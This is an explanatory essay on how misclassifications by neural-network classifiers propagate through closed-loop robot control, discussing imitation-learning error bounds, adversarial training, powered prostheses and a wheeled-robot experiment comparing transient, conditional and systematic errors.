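# Transient, conditional and systematic classifier errors in closed-loop robot control

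## How a classifier's mistake reaches a robot's motors

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a wheeled robot that ran on two neural networks, one to steer it and one to switch it between idle and active. On recorded data, the steering network was wrong about 15% of the time and the switching network less than 2%. The steering network still got the robot through every test scenario, but the switching network twice changed the robot's state without a command from its operator.

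The team graded steering by whole scenarios and switching by counting unwanted changes of state, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, nobody could have predicted the robot's behaviour from the two error rates. The same problem arises in any machine whose movements depend on a learned classifier, such as a robotic mower, an automated car or a powered artificial leg. An error rate that is harmless in one of these machines can be disastrous in another.

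### What a misclassification rate counts

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. In the robots discussed here, it is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers, and the input is a sensor reading. The steering network on the wheeled robot takes 541 distances from a laser scanner and outputs one of seven labels: stay, forward, backward, or one of four turns to the left or right. The switching network takes a camera image of the operator and outputs "idle", "enable" or "disable", depending on the gesture. Engineers collect examples with known correct labels, and a training program adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs mostly match those labels, so nobody writes the rules that connect readings to labels.

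A network can fit its training examples by nearly memorising them, so engineers hold some examples back as a validation set. The steering network had 2,705 scans for training and 570 for validation. Validation accuracy is the share of validation examples that the network labels correctly, and the misclassification rate is the share it labels incorrectly. In the general example of accuracy in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 40 correct predictions and 10 incorrect ones give an accuracy of 80%. The misclassification rate is then 20%.

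Even a low error rate produces many wrong labels when a network runs for hours. Bauer (2020) built a classifier for a do-it-yourself robotic lawn mower that sorts images into grass and not grass, with 98% accuracy on the evaluation data. Worx, which makes a commercial mower with a camera, advertises that its chip processes 20 frames a second. These figures come from different machines, but as an illustration, a mower with that accuracy and frame rate would receive a wrong label every 2.5 seconds on average, or 1,440 an hour. It might still cut the lawn well, depending largely on how the wrong labels cluster. Neighbouring frames look nearly identical, so a network that mistakes a patch of moss for paving in one frame will probably do so in the next, and the mistakes will tend to come in runs.

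The rate also holds only for data that resemble the validation data. For a follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) collected 459 new gesture images, taking care to avoid accidental similarities in time or place to the old ones. Networks of the same design as the original switching network averaged 93.5% on the new images, while the original had scored 98.4% on its validation set. The training recipes differed, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the new images, but one would expect a drop of this sort.

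### From a label to the motors

A robot repeatedly senses, decides and acts in control cycles, and the number of cycles per second is the control frequency. In one cycle of the steering robot, the laser scanner sweeps the room and returns 541 distances. The network scores each of the seven labels and picks the label with the highest score, such as "left forward". Software converts that label into wheel speeds, the motors turn, and the robot moves a little. The next scan starts from the new position, so the robot's last action has changed the input to its next decision. Engineers call this a closed loop. A validation set has no such loop, because the network's answer to one example doesn't affect which example comes next. Lechner and colleagues note that experiments on research datasets in their field often report static scores, while learned controllers run in a closed loop on a robot.

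A wrong label can enter the control loop in three ways, and the way it enters strongly affects how long the mistake lasts.

A classifier's mistake is shortest-lived when each label controls the motors for only one cycle. The steering network works this way, and so would the simplest camera mower, which would drive on when it saw grass ahead and turn when it saw anything else. Worx's *Instant classic* describes a network that distinguishes grass from obstacles to determine what to mow and what to avoid. If the software treats each frame independently, one false "grass" label lasts a twentieth of a second. A mower travelling at half a metre a second covers two and a half centimetres in that time, and the next correct label turns it away. This is acceptable if the next label is correct and nothing delicate lies within that distance. How much a loop can correct depends on the robot's dynamics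 as well as its labels.

Many robots pass each label to a filter or tracker, software that carries an estimate from one cycle to the next and adjusts it with each new label. A car might brake for a pedestrian only after the label has appeared in three frames out of five, so a single false "pedestrian" has no effect. But a wrong estimate, once established, remains after the label that caused it has gone. *Whole Body Awareness for Controlling a Robotic Transfemoral Prosthesis* gives an example from a motorised leg for people who have lost a leg above the knee. The leg's software steps through the phases of a stride in a fixed order. If it gets the first phase after a standing start wrong, it falls out of step with the wearer and may need a full stride to recover. With one wearer, the software mistook a leg that was still bearing weight for one swinging forward, and unlocked the knee. None of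 these mistakes in starting and stopping affected more than one stride, and the wearers reported no trouble.

A label can also trigger a mode switch, a change of operating state that lasts until something reverses it. On the wheeled robot, a single "enable" hands control to the steering network, which then drives until a "disable" arrives. In powered artificial legs, an everyday example, software chooses among modes such as level walking and stair descent, and the mode governs how the knee behaves. According to *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, a wrong or late choice means poorly matched assistance at best and a catastrophic loss of balance at worst. The same review suggests that this is why many commercial legs leave the switch to the wearer. Classifiers for the job have reached error rates in the low single digits, but even a 2% rate would mean a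 hundred wrong labels in five thousand steps. *Intuitive and versatile bionic legs*, a perspective from 2024, argues that thousands of steps a day call for near-perfect classification.

Switching required a more accurate network than steering did. From trials on the physical robot, Lechner and colleagues estimated that the gesture network needed a validation accuracy above 90% and the steering network one above 80%. These are rules of thumb from one robot, but they can be compared because both networks were used for the same job.

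Robots often have several layers of control between the classifier's label and the motors. In the hip exoskeleton of *Locomotion Mode Recognition with Inertial Signals for Hip Joint Exoskeleton*, the top layer recognises how the wearer is walking and selects a torque curve, which sets how hard the device pushes at each point of the stride. A middle layer tracks that curve, and a bottom layer drives the motors. If the top layer picks the wrong curve, the device pushes wrongly even when the two lower layers work perfectly.

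### Errors and failures

Here, an error is a wrong output, and a failure is an event in which the whole system does harm or misses its task. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as a departure of the delivered service from correct service, and an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) applies similar terms to highly automated driving. It treats a false detection as an error of the network and needless braking as a failure of the car, and stresses that many errors never cause a failure. Whether a wrong label counts as an error or a failure depends on where one draws the system boundary. It is a failure if the system is the classifier alone, but if the system is the whole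 robot, it is an error that may lead to a failure.

Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why an error may have no effect. The system may contain redundancy, deliberate or accidental, that blocks the effect, or the faulty part of the state may never be used or may be overwritten in time. The mower's single bad frame is an example of overwriting. The wheeled robot gives an example of an error that is never used, because a mistaken "enable" changes nothing when the robot is already enabled. Lechner and colleagues did not count such errors. Their two false changes of state include only errors that had an effect, so the classifier could have produced many more wrong labels.

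In artificial legs, a common classifier error can do little harm. *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, a review of legs that take signals from the wearer's muscles, reports that the most common confusion is between ramps and level ground. This confusion is also among the mildest, because the two gaits are so similar that the settings for one work tolerably for the other. *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration* (2025) points out that some commercial legs have no ramp mode. In those legs, confusing a ramp ascent with level walking could not change anything. The review also describes experiments by Zhang and colleagues on errors in the control of a powered knee. Whether an error disturbed the walker's stability depended on when in the stride it came and how much it changed the mechanical work done around the knee.

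Mistakes tend to be most dangerous when the terrain changes. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* separates errors at transitions, such as the top of a staircase, from errors during steady walking. Transitional errors can be especially destabilising and are more likely to injure, while steady-state errors are harder to anticipate and more frustrating. Error rates are also much higher at transitions. Because most steps are steady, an average over all steps understates the error rate at transitions, where a mistake is more likely to cause injury.

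A robot's mechanics, rather than its software, can protect against a classifier's mistake. The hip exoskeleton pushes the leg only forwards and backwards, moves freely from side to side and has some give, so its developers think a wrong label is less likely to make the wearer fall. They also note that mismatched assistance over long use can increase the wearer's energy use and risk of falling, so errors with no visible effect on any one step may still add up.

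A count of wrong labels also misses some of the ways a classifier can impair a robot's control. *A Neural Network-Based Gait Phase Classification Method* sorts the mistakes of an exoskeleton's classifier into switches that come too early, switches that come too late, and switches made when the phase has not changed. A plain success rate does not distinguish between these, and the paper calls for further criteria because the errors affect the wearer's comfort and safety. In the hip exoskeleton, the average delay at transitions ranged from 300 to 1,000 milliseconds, which is long enough for the device to apply the old terrain's torque curve to a step on the new terrain, even though the classifier soon arrives at the right label.

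### Adversarial training and the points in dispute

The whole debate involves adversarial training, an attempt to make networks resist adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a network gives it a wrong label. According to NIST (2025), the American standards institute, the attacker can choose which wrong label, and people may see no change in the picture. Lechner and colleagues turned a stop command into an activation command by shifting each colour value in the image by no more than 2 steps on a scale of 256. In adversarial training, the training program keeps generating altered inputs of this kind and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. This lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, a trade-off that NIST describes as inherent. On a standard collection of small photographs, Lechner and colleagues cite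 accuracy of more than 96% for ordinary training and 89% for a method that won a competition in adversarial robustness. How much the lost accuracy matters for a robot depends on which inputs it misclassifies and what it is doing at the time.

There are three approaches to deciding what to measure in a robot whose controller uses a classifier. The first is to measure the average error rate, on the reasoning that fewer mistakes leave fewer chances of harm. The second is to identify whether the network's errors are transient (a wrong output at an isolated input whose close neighbours are all classified correctly), conditional (confined to a region of inputs) or systematic (present on every input). The third is to measure the risk of the whole system and consider the classifier's errors only insofar as they contribute to it. The choice between them depends on when feedback compensates for an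 error, what changes when the robot cannot undo an action, whether adversarial training produces worse errors than it removes, and whether anyone can tell the kinds of error apart before they do harm.

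## The view that the average error rate is the right measure

An engineer can compute a misclassification rate in minutes from recorded data, without risking a robot. Because the rate is one number on a fixed scale, a team can use it to compare two networks for the same job or to set pass marks, such as the 90% accuracy for gestures and 80% for steering on the wheeled robot. Several theorems in imitation learning also support using the rate. They cap a robot's loss of performance at its error rate multiplied by a few other quantities, so as long as those quantities are moderate, a low enough rate guarantees good performance regardless of which mistakes remain.

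In imitation learning, an expert (usually a person) performs a task while a computer records each state (the situation of the robot and its surroundings) and the action the expert chose. A training program then fits a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state. If the actions come from a fixed list, the policy is a classifier and the expert's choice is the correct label. One can treat the steering network as such a policy, with its seven labels as the actions.

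### Errors on the expert's states

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learned policy's mistakes can compound, and worked out how badly. Suppose a run lasts T control cycles and each cycle costs the robot between 0 and 1, say 1 for every cycle it spends off its path. Let ε be the share of the expert's states in which the classifier disagrees with the expert. Then, on average over runs,

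cost with the classifier ≤ cost with the expert + T²ε.

Until its first mistake, the robot does what the expert would do, so it meets the kinds of state on which the engineers measured ε. The chance of at least one mistake in T cycles is therefore at most Tε. After the first mistake, the robot may be in states that no demonstration covered, where ε no longer applies. In the worst case it incurs the maximum loss in every remaining cycle, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by this loss gives a bound of T²ε.

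Errors do compound this badly in some problems. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each output as the input for the next prediction. His formula applies to a sequence of two possible values, where one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake reverses the error. With an error rate of 0.001 and 1,000 outputs, the expected number of wrong outputs is 1 if every prediction starts from a correct input, but about 284 if the program uses its own outputs.

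Ross and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained four classifiers, one per button, to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-optimal planning program. Extra demonstrations did not help. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the classifiers never learned what to do when standing right against one, and the player often got stuck there. A validation set taken from the planner's own games would also lack those situations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in a closed loop, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot meets.

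### Errors on the robot's own states

A better bound holds if ε is measured on the states the robot itself reaches. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

The handover to the expert is only a step in the proof and doesn't happen on a real robot. The proof starts with a run that the expert controls throughout, then lets the classifier control the first cycle, then the first two, and so on until the classifier controls all T. Each change replaces the expert's action in only one cycle, so it raises the expected cost by at most u times the chance that the classifier disagrees with the expert in that cycle. Together, the T changes raise the expected cost by at most uTε.

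The theorem requires the cost of each cycle to lie between 0 and 1, and ε must count every disagreement with the expert as a full error (or use a measure that is never smaller). The limit u must hold for every action in every state that the robot reaches. The bound is relative to the expert's performance, so a robot that copies a careless driver can satisfy it and still drive carelessly.

Measuring ε in this way takes more work than scoring a validation set, because somebody has to run the robot and ask the expert for the right action in each state it visits. Ross and colleagues turned this into a training method, DAgger, in which the current policy drives, the expert labels the states it visits, and the program retrains the policy on all the data collected so far. They tested it on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a driver can fall off at any point. A policy trained only on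 the expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all very similar and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the policy stopped falling off the track.

If T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a run at the mower's 20 frames a second lasts 50 seconds and has one wrong label on average. The T²ε bound is then 1,000, which is the highest cost a run can have, so it guarantees nothing. The uTε bound is u. If u is 1, the classifier adds at most 1 to a total cost that could have reached 1,000. If u is close to 1,000, the second bound also guarantees almost nothing, and the error rate would have to fall to about one in a million to bring that bound down to 1.

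### The cost of one mistake

So the theorem does not use the error rate alone. The constant u accounts for whether the robot can recover from a mistake. If a mower drives briefly towards a flowerbed and turns away at the next correct label, it loses a few cycles at most. If a robot drives off a ledge near the start of a run, it loses every remaining cycle and u is close to T. Ross and colleagues note that u stays small when the expert could return to its usual states within a few steps. Experimenters can measure a related quantity, recoverability, which is the probability that the robot still succeeds from the state an error has left it in, whereas u describes the worst case.

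The value of u depends on how the engineer defines the cost. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u cannot exceed 1 near either the ledge or the flowerbed, because there are no further disagreements once the expert takes over. The bound then limits only the number of wrong labels. To bound damage, the engineer has to include it in the cost, and u will then grow for the robot near the ledge.

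The same arithmetic could explain why the wheeled robot had more trouble with its switching network than with its less accurate steering network. If the error rates in closed-loop use were 2% for switching and 15% for steering, switching would have the higher bound even if u were only about eight times as large for a false change of state as for a wrong turn.

Defenders of the error rate have a good argument when the comparison is between two networks on one robot doing one task. T and u are then the same for both, so the network with the lower ε has the smaller guaranteed bound on the extra cost. Its actual cost may still be higher, because the extra cost is exactly the sum of what each mistake adds, and the proof gets the bound by replacing each of those amounts with u. Suppose one network is wrong in 0.1% of cycles, always where a mistake adds 100 to the cost, and another is wrong in 1%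 of cycles, always where a mistake adds 1. Over 1,000 cycles, the first network adds 100 to the cost and the second adds 10. With u = 100 for both, the bounds are 100 and 1,000, so ranking the networks by their bounds gives the wrong order.

A fair reply is that a bound is supposed to cover the worst pattern of errors. Engineers who cannot predict where a network will fail can still rely on it, provided they have a sound upper limit for u. A small value of uTε is therefore a good reason to accept a network, but a large value is a weak reason to reject one, since the harm from each actual mistake may be much smaller than u.

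### When longer runs stop making things worse

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the T² growth can disappear if training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a network more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. This loss is already standard. For more than a decade, the growth had looked like a basic weakness of learning from recorded demonstrations alone.

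Their proof treats each run as a whole. If p is the probability that the policy departs from the expert at least once in a run, and R is the range of the total reward, the loss of performance is at most R times p. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, p shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations and does not depend on T. This requires that the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and that the range of policies it can express does not grow with T, which usually means using the same network in every cycle. If only success or failure at the end counts, R is fixed and the bound on the loss does not grow with the length of the run. If the policy can earn or lose a point in every cycle, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

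Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, keeping total reward on the same scale for every run length. Performance relative to the expert did not worsen as runs got longer. They caution that the theory may not cover practical problems, such as a network that cannot quite represent the expert.

This is consistent with the earlier bound, because p is the share of runs that contain any mistake, while ε is the error rate per cycle. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, independent mistakes would make p about 63%. If the same number of mistakes instead filled one run in every thousand and left the rest perfect, p would be only 0.1%. For long runs, a team would therefore learn more from p than from ε, and it can compute p from the same recordings if it keeps the cycles from each run together.

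### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The older theorems assume that an action is either right or wrong. This works for seven steering labels but not for a policy that outputs a motor speed, because the output will almost never exactly equal the expert's, and ε is then 1. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved a formal version of this point and then studied what happens when error is measured as the distance between the two actions.

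They found that the error can grow much faster than T². They constructed tasks in which the expert acts smoothly and disturbances die away quickly by themselves, yet any smooth policy without randomness has an error that grows at least as fast as 1.05 to the power T, up to a ceiling. That is a factor of about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. If the machine is unstable without a controller, the factor can be 2 to the power T, and no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid it.

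The proof uses two machines that look identical in the demonstrations but need different corrections. A correction that steadies one makes the other unstable, and because the expert never strays, the learner cannot tell from the recordings which machine it has. In a simulation of such a task, the validation loss fell during training while performance in actual runs got worse. This is a counterexample to the idea that a lower average error means a better robot, although Simchowitz and colleagues had designed the task to be hard.

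This exponential growth can be prevented. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that ordinary training works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that two common practices also prevent it. If the machine settles by itself, the policy can carry out several actions, called a chunk, before taking a new observation. If it does not, the expert can add random noise to the actions during the demonstrations, so that the recordings include corrections. Zhang and colleagues describe stability, the tendency of disturbances to die away, as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. Here it takes the place of u in the older bound.

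Many robots fall between the two cases because their designers sort continuous actions into bins and train a classifier to pick the bin. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves an upper limit on the error of such robots, which grows with the square of the run length and includes the error from rounding. The limit requires stable dynamics and a smoothness condition on the policy, and matching lower limits suggest that it cannot generally be improved. A robot with binned actions can therefore avoid exponential growth in error, but its classifier's error rate is not enough to show that it does.

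The chance of failure can change while the average error stays the same. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) shows this for the low-level controller that moves a joint towards the position a policy commands. The paper's upper limit on the chance of failure includes the validation loss multiplied by the amount the controller amplifies errors. Stiffer settings amplify errors more and stronger damping amplifies them less, so ranking the settings by validation loss alone can give the wrong order.

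In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on 90 simulated manipulation tasks. They trained networks to predict 20 actions at a time and ran each network in two ways, executing either ten actions or one before taking a new observation. On several tasks, the two ways had nearly the same error on held-out demonstrations but very different success rates. Part of their explanation is that an action predicted from an older observation is based on a state in which less error has built up.

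Even a correct multiplier for a whole task may hide large differences between states. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) added small errors to the actions of simulated robots at individual states in twelve tasks and measured whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. For most states, the result was too small or too uncertain to tell which. In the rest, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, at a rate that depended on the state. A single constant for the whole task must cover the worst state, so it will overstate the effect of mistakes made in the others.

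## The view that the kind of error matters: transient, conditional and systematic

An error rate does not show where the mistakes occur. Suppose two robots each misread 2% of their inputs, one at scattered points throughout a building and the other only in front of glass doors. Taking several readings and going with the majority would remove most of the scattered mistakes. It would not help at the glass doors, where every reading is wrong, but an engineer could collect more training data there or keep the robot away from them.

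Lechner and colleagues proposed terms for such differences in their paper on the wheeled robot. They argued that accuracy alone may not reflect how well a robot performs, because robots differ in what they need most. A feedback loop may need stability above all, while a vehicle's route planner may need to follow its instructions faithfully. They therefore asked how the accuracy lost through adversarial training is distributed across a robot's behaviour.

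### The three definitions

A network f turns a sensor reading x into an output f(x), and y is the correct output. A loss function L(y, f(x)) measures how bad the output is, and any loss above a threshold η counts as an error. D is the set of every pair (x, y) that the robot can encounter. It is finite because sensors and motor commands have finite precision.

A transient error is a pair (x′, y′) in D such that

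L(y′, f(x′)) > η, but L(y, f(x)) < η for every (x, y) with 0 < ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for the distance between two readings. The network is wrong at x′ and right at every other reading within ε of it. (Here ε is a distance, whereas in the bounds from imitation learning it was an error rate.)

A conditional error is a region S of D such that

average of L over S > η, and average of L over the rest of D < η.

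A network has a systematic error if

L(y, f(x)) > η for every (x, y) in D.

Lechner and colleagues illustrated the three kinds of error with a one-dimensional learning problem. In a made-up problem of this type, a robot measures its distance from a wall in whole centimetres, from 0 to 100. It passes the reading through a network that should return it unchanged, and halts if the output is 30 or less. The loss is the gap between output and reading, η is 4 and ε is 3.

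- If the network returns 20 for a reading of 57 but is right for all the other readings from 54 to 60, the error at 57 is transient.
- If it returns 10 too much for every reading under 45 and is right for the rest, the readings under 45 form a conditional error. The robot stops 20 centimetres from the wall instead of 30.
- If it returns 5 too much for every reading, the error is systematic, and the robot always stops at 25 centimetres.

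Lechner and colleagues expected each kind of error to affect a robot differently. A transient error might make the robot's behaviour diverge when it occurs. A conditional error can distort behaviour locally and lead the robot into unsafe states, and a systematic error shifts the baseline for all of the data. They did not rank the kinds by danger or present transient errors as harmless.

### Are the other two special cases of the conditional error?

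Lechner and colleagues also claimed that transient and systematic errors are special cases of conditional errors. For a systematic error, the region S is the whole of D, and every loss exceeds η, so the average does too. But nothing lies outside S, so the second condition refers to the average of an empty set, and the claim works only if one drops that condition.

For a transient error, S is the single point x′, so its average loss is the loss at x′. The network could be wrong on average at readings far from x′, so the paper compares x′ only with its surroundings, not with all the rest of D. The printed formula includes only readings at a distance of exactly ε, presumably a slip for "at most ε". The claim therefore holds for transient errors if "the rest of D" means the neighbourhood of x′, which differs from its meaning in the original definition.

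A theorem in the paper links a general form of adversarial training to conditional errors. Because the paper treats transient and systematic errors as special cases of conditional ones, it concludes that adversarial training can cause them too. This does not follow, because a link to conditional errors in general does not show that the training ever causes either special case.

### Problems with the definitions

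The definitions have other weaknesses, which Lechner and colleagues do not discuss but which follow from the wording.

The strict definition of systematic error hardly ever applies to a classifier. The natural loss for a classifier is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, with η between 0 and 1, so a systematic error means a wrong label on every possible input. Even random guessing among seven labels would be right about one time in seven. The worst steering network on the wheeled robot was right on 53.2% of its validation scans, so it had no systematic error in this sense.

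People usually use "systematic" to mean something milder, a constant bias. Even a classifier with an extreme bias can fail to meet the definition. In their follow-up, Lechner and colleagues trained some gesture networks so heavily on altered images that the networks scored only about 41.7% on the 459 new images. Of those images, 190 (41.4%) showed the idle gesture, so these networks may have classified nearly every image as idle. If so, they were right on the idle images and wrong on the others, which would make their error conditional.

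The kind of error also depends on which part of the software is examined. The distance network whose output is always 5 too high has a systematic error. But the robot uses that output only to choose between driving and halting, and it chooses wrongly only at readings from 26 to 30. As a two-label classifier, the robot has a conditional error and a misclassification rate of about 5%.

The choice of loss also affects what counts as an error. With the logarithmic loss that is standard in training, a network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 has a loss of about 1.2. This counts as an error if an engineer sets η at 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of one half. Yet 0.3 may be the highest of seven probabilities, in which case the network chooses the correct label and the robot acts correctly.

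The definition of a conditional error is too broad, because it fits almost every classifier. If S is the set of all inputs that a network gets wrong, and the loss is always 0 or 1, then the average loss is 1 inside S and 0 outside it. Any network with at least one wrong answer and one right answer therefore has a conditional error, however randomly the wrong answers are scattered. The term becomes informative only if the definition requires a description of the region that doesn't refer to the mistakes, such as "readings under 45 centimetres" or "the operator is wearing a surgical mask".

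Researchers who study image networks have tried to make this requirement precise. They call such regions error slices, and *GH-ESD* (2025) describes them as "systematic failures on semantically coherent subsets" of the data. "Systematic" here means roughly what Lechner and colleagues call conditional. The method builds hypotheses about where a network fails and then checks them statistically. To test such methods, its developers had experts mark slices among the real failures of several object detectors and a network that outlines objects.

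*CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks slices because some of them reflect noise rather than a consistent weakness. A slice scores highly if its images share the same kind of wrong prediction and lie close together when described by a set of concepts. The score also includes a factor of 1 − exp(−N/τ), where N is the effective number of images in the slice and τ is a constant. If τ were 20, this factor would be about 0.99 for a slice with 100 images but about 0.05 for a slice with one, so an isolated mistake would rank near the bottom.

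Criteria like these would fix the definition of a conditional error, although whether an error counts as conditional would then be a matter of degree. Requiring the same wrong prediction throughout a region is especially sensible for a robot, because repeated wrong turns to the left add up, while wrong turns to both sides can partly cancel.

The definition of a transient error concerns only the distance between inputs, not how long the error lasts. If the reading changes in every control cycle, and never by more than ε, the reading after a transient error is one of its close neighbours. The network handles that reading correctly, so the error lasts exactly one cycle.

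Without this condition, a transient error can last indefinitely. The earlier robot, which gets 20 when its distance reading is 57, halts because 20 is below 30. Since it is standing still, the next reading is also 57, and it never moves again. Sensor noise would probably free it by changing the reading, and a scanner that measures 541 distances will rarely return the same scan twice. But the robot would then recover because of the noise, rather than because the error is transient.

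A conditional error can also be brief. The mower in the earlier example moves 2.5 centimetres between pictures, so if its network fails only along a strip 2 centimetres wide, the mower gets at most one wrong label as it crosses. When a label triggers a mode switch, neither the size of the failure region nor the duration of the error determines how long the effect lasts.

Whether an error is transient also depends on the choice of ε. If the distance robot reads whole centimetres and ε is half a centimetre, no reading has neighbours, so every mistake counts as transient. If ε is 3 centimetres, mistakes on two adjacent readings are not transient, even if the network is right everywhere else.

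Almost no errors on camera images fit the strict definition of a transient error. A network's scores change gradually with its input, so a wrong label nearly always stays the same when one colour value of one pixel changes by one step. The misclassified image then has a misclassified neighbour and is not isolated. In practice, a transient error has to mean a small region of misclassified inputs instead of a single point.

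Nobody can check all the neighbours of an image. The gesture images measure 256 by 256 pixels, so each has 196,608 colour values. If each value may stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible neighbours has more than 93,000 digits. One could count as neighbours only the images that the camera would produce, but there is no list of those. Lechner and colleagues inferred the kinds of error from driving tests and gave no values of η or of the neighbourhood for their robot's networks.

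### The robot experiment

When active, the wheeled robot follows its operator, facing them from about a metre away. Lechner and colleagues chose this task because the robot's behaviour depends entirely on its two networks.

For the gesture network, the team started with ResNet50, a common image network already trained on a large collection of photographs. To avoid overfitting, they retrained only its last few layers, using 1,825 images of the three gestures. They trained one version in the ordinary way and two others with adversarial training, in which a program could change each colour value by up to 1 or 2 steps out of 256. The program used the fast gradient sign method, which calculates once per image whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, then shifts every value in the direction that would.

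The nine-layer steering network came in four versions, one with ordinary training and three with what the team called safety-domain training. This method penalises the network for its worst output anywhere within regions that the engineer defines, called safety domains. These regions are larger than the small changes to each training example used in adversarial training.

The team wanted to stop the robot from driving forward into an object, so they defined a domain for each of 240 laser rays and ruled out all three forward labels inside these domains. At level 1, a scan belongs to a domain if three neighbouring rays measure 20 centimetres or less and all the others measure 3 metres or less. At level 2, one short ray is enough. Level 3 raises the limit for the other rays to 4 metres. Each level includes all the scans from the level before.

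To enforce the rule, the program used interval bound propagation, which follows a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and calculates limits on the output. This guarantees that no scan in the domain produces a forward label, which testing individual scans could not do.

The team tested every version in seven scenarios:

| Network | Training | Validation accuracy | Result in seven scenarios |
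|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | Ordinary | 98.4% | 2 false mode switches |
| Gestures | Adversarial, 1 step | 92.8% | 2 false mode switches |
| Gestures | Adversarial, 2 steps | 71.9% | 18 false mode switches |
| Steering | Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 scenarios completed |
| Steering | Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 scenarios completed |
| Steering | Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 scenarios completed |
| Steering | Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 scenarios completed |

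An attacker could trick only one of the four steering networks into driving forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. That network completed all seven scenarios, and the other three drove worse.

Lechner and colleagues concluded that the adversarially trained gesture network made transient errors, because its mistakes were spread evenly over the scenarios. They classed the errors of the safety-trained steering networks as conditional because the level 2 and 3 networks failed in every scenario where the level 1 network failed, and because the level 1 and 2 networks failed only while driving forward, close to the border of the safety domains.

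### How well the evidence supports the kinds

The 18 false switches were spread somewhat unevenly across the seven scenarios. Five occurred while the robot drove forward and backward, four while it was supposed to stay idle, three when the operator wore a surgical mask, three under artificial light with the robot idle, and one in each of the other three scenarios. If all seven scenarios were equally risky, chance would produce a spread at least this uneven about 40% of the time. The counts are therefore compatible with equal risk, but 18 events are too few to reveal a moderate difference in risk between scenarios.

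An even spread would not prove that the errors were isolated in input space either. Suppose the network mistook a half-raised left arm for "enable". Operators probably raise an arm now and then in every scenario, so this conditional error would appear in all of them. To find out whether the errors were isolated, someone would have to look at the images that caused the false switches and test the network on similar ones.

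The evidence about steering is a little better, because the failures were all in tight spaces. The level 1 network failed at driving around boxes and along a narrow hallway, and the level 2 network failed at both and also at driving through a gate. The nesting of these failures is weak evidence, because some scenarios are harder than others, and a network that got worse in any way would probably fail the hardest ones first.

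The fact that the failures occurred only in forward motion is more informative, since the training forbade only forward labels. But a robot that follows someone probably drives forward most of the time. If it did so 70% of the time, and failures were independent and equally likely at any moment, there would be about a 17% chance that all five failures in levels 1 and 2 would occur in forward motion. Both networks also managed to park in a garage and drive out of a corner, which bring the robot close to obstacles too.

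Seven successes in seven scenarios are too few to show that a network is reliable. If it fails with probability p each time, it completes all seven with probability (1 − p)⁷, which is 5% when p is about 35%. So at 95% confidence, the steering network with ordinary training could have a failure rate as high as 35%. This calculation treats the seven different scenarios as repetitions of one test.

Some of the differences in the table could also be luck. If level 1 training had no effect, both failures in its comparison with ordinary training would fall on the level 1 network 23% of the time. For the three failures at level 2, the figure is about 10%. The collapse at level 3 is much harder to explain by chance, since it would happen only once in 3,432 times if the training had no effect. The rise from 2 to 18 false switches is also hard to explain by chance. It would happen about once in 5,000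 times if both gesture networks were equally prone to false switches and each switch were an independent event.

The accuracies are also uncertain. The follow-up by Lechner and colleagues gives a total of 2,029 gesture images, which leaves about 200 for validation after the 1,825 used in training. An accuracy of 98.4% then means about three mistakes, which is compatible with a true error rate between about 0.3% and 4%. The 2021 paper also reports only one network for each type of training. When the team later trained the steering networks five times each, the accuracy at level 2 varied with a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. The gap between levels 1 and 2 in the original experiment was 3.4 points, so it may be due more to chance variation between training runs than to the rules.

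This experiment could not show that the kind of error matters more than the rate, even if it were much larger. As training became stricter, the networks made more errors and, if the team's interpretation is right, different kinds of errors, so either change could explain worse performance. Someone who thinks the average error rate is what matters could also point out that within each network, performance never improved as accuracy fell.

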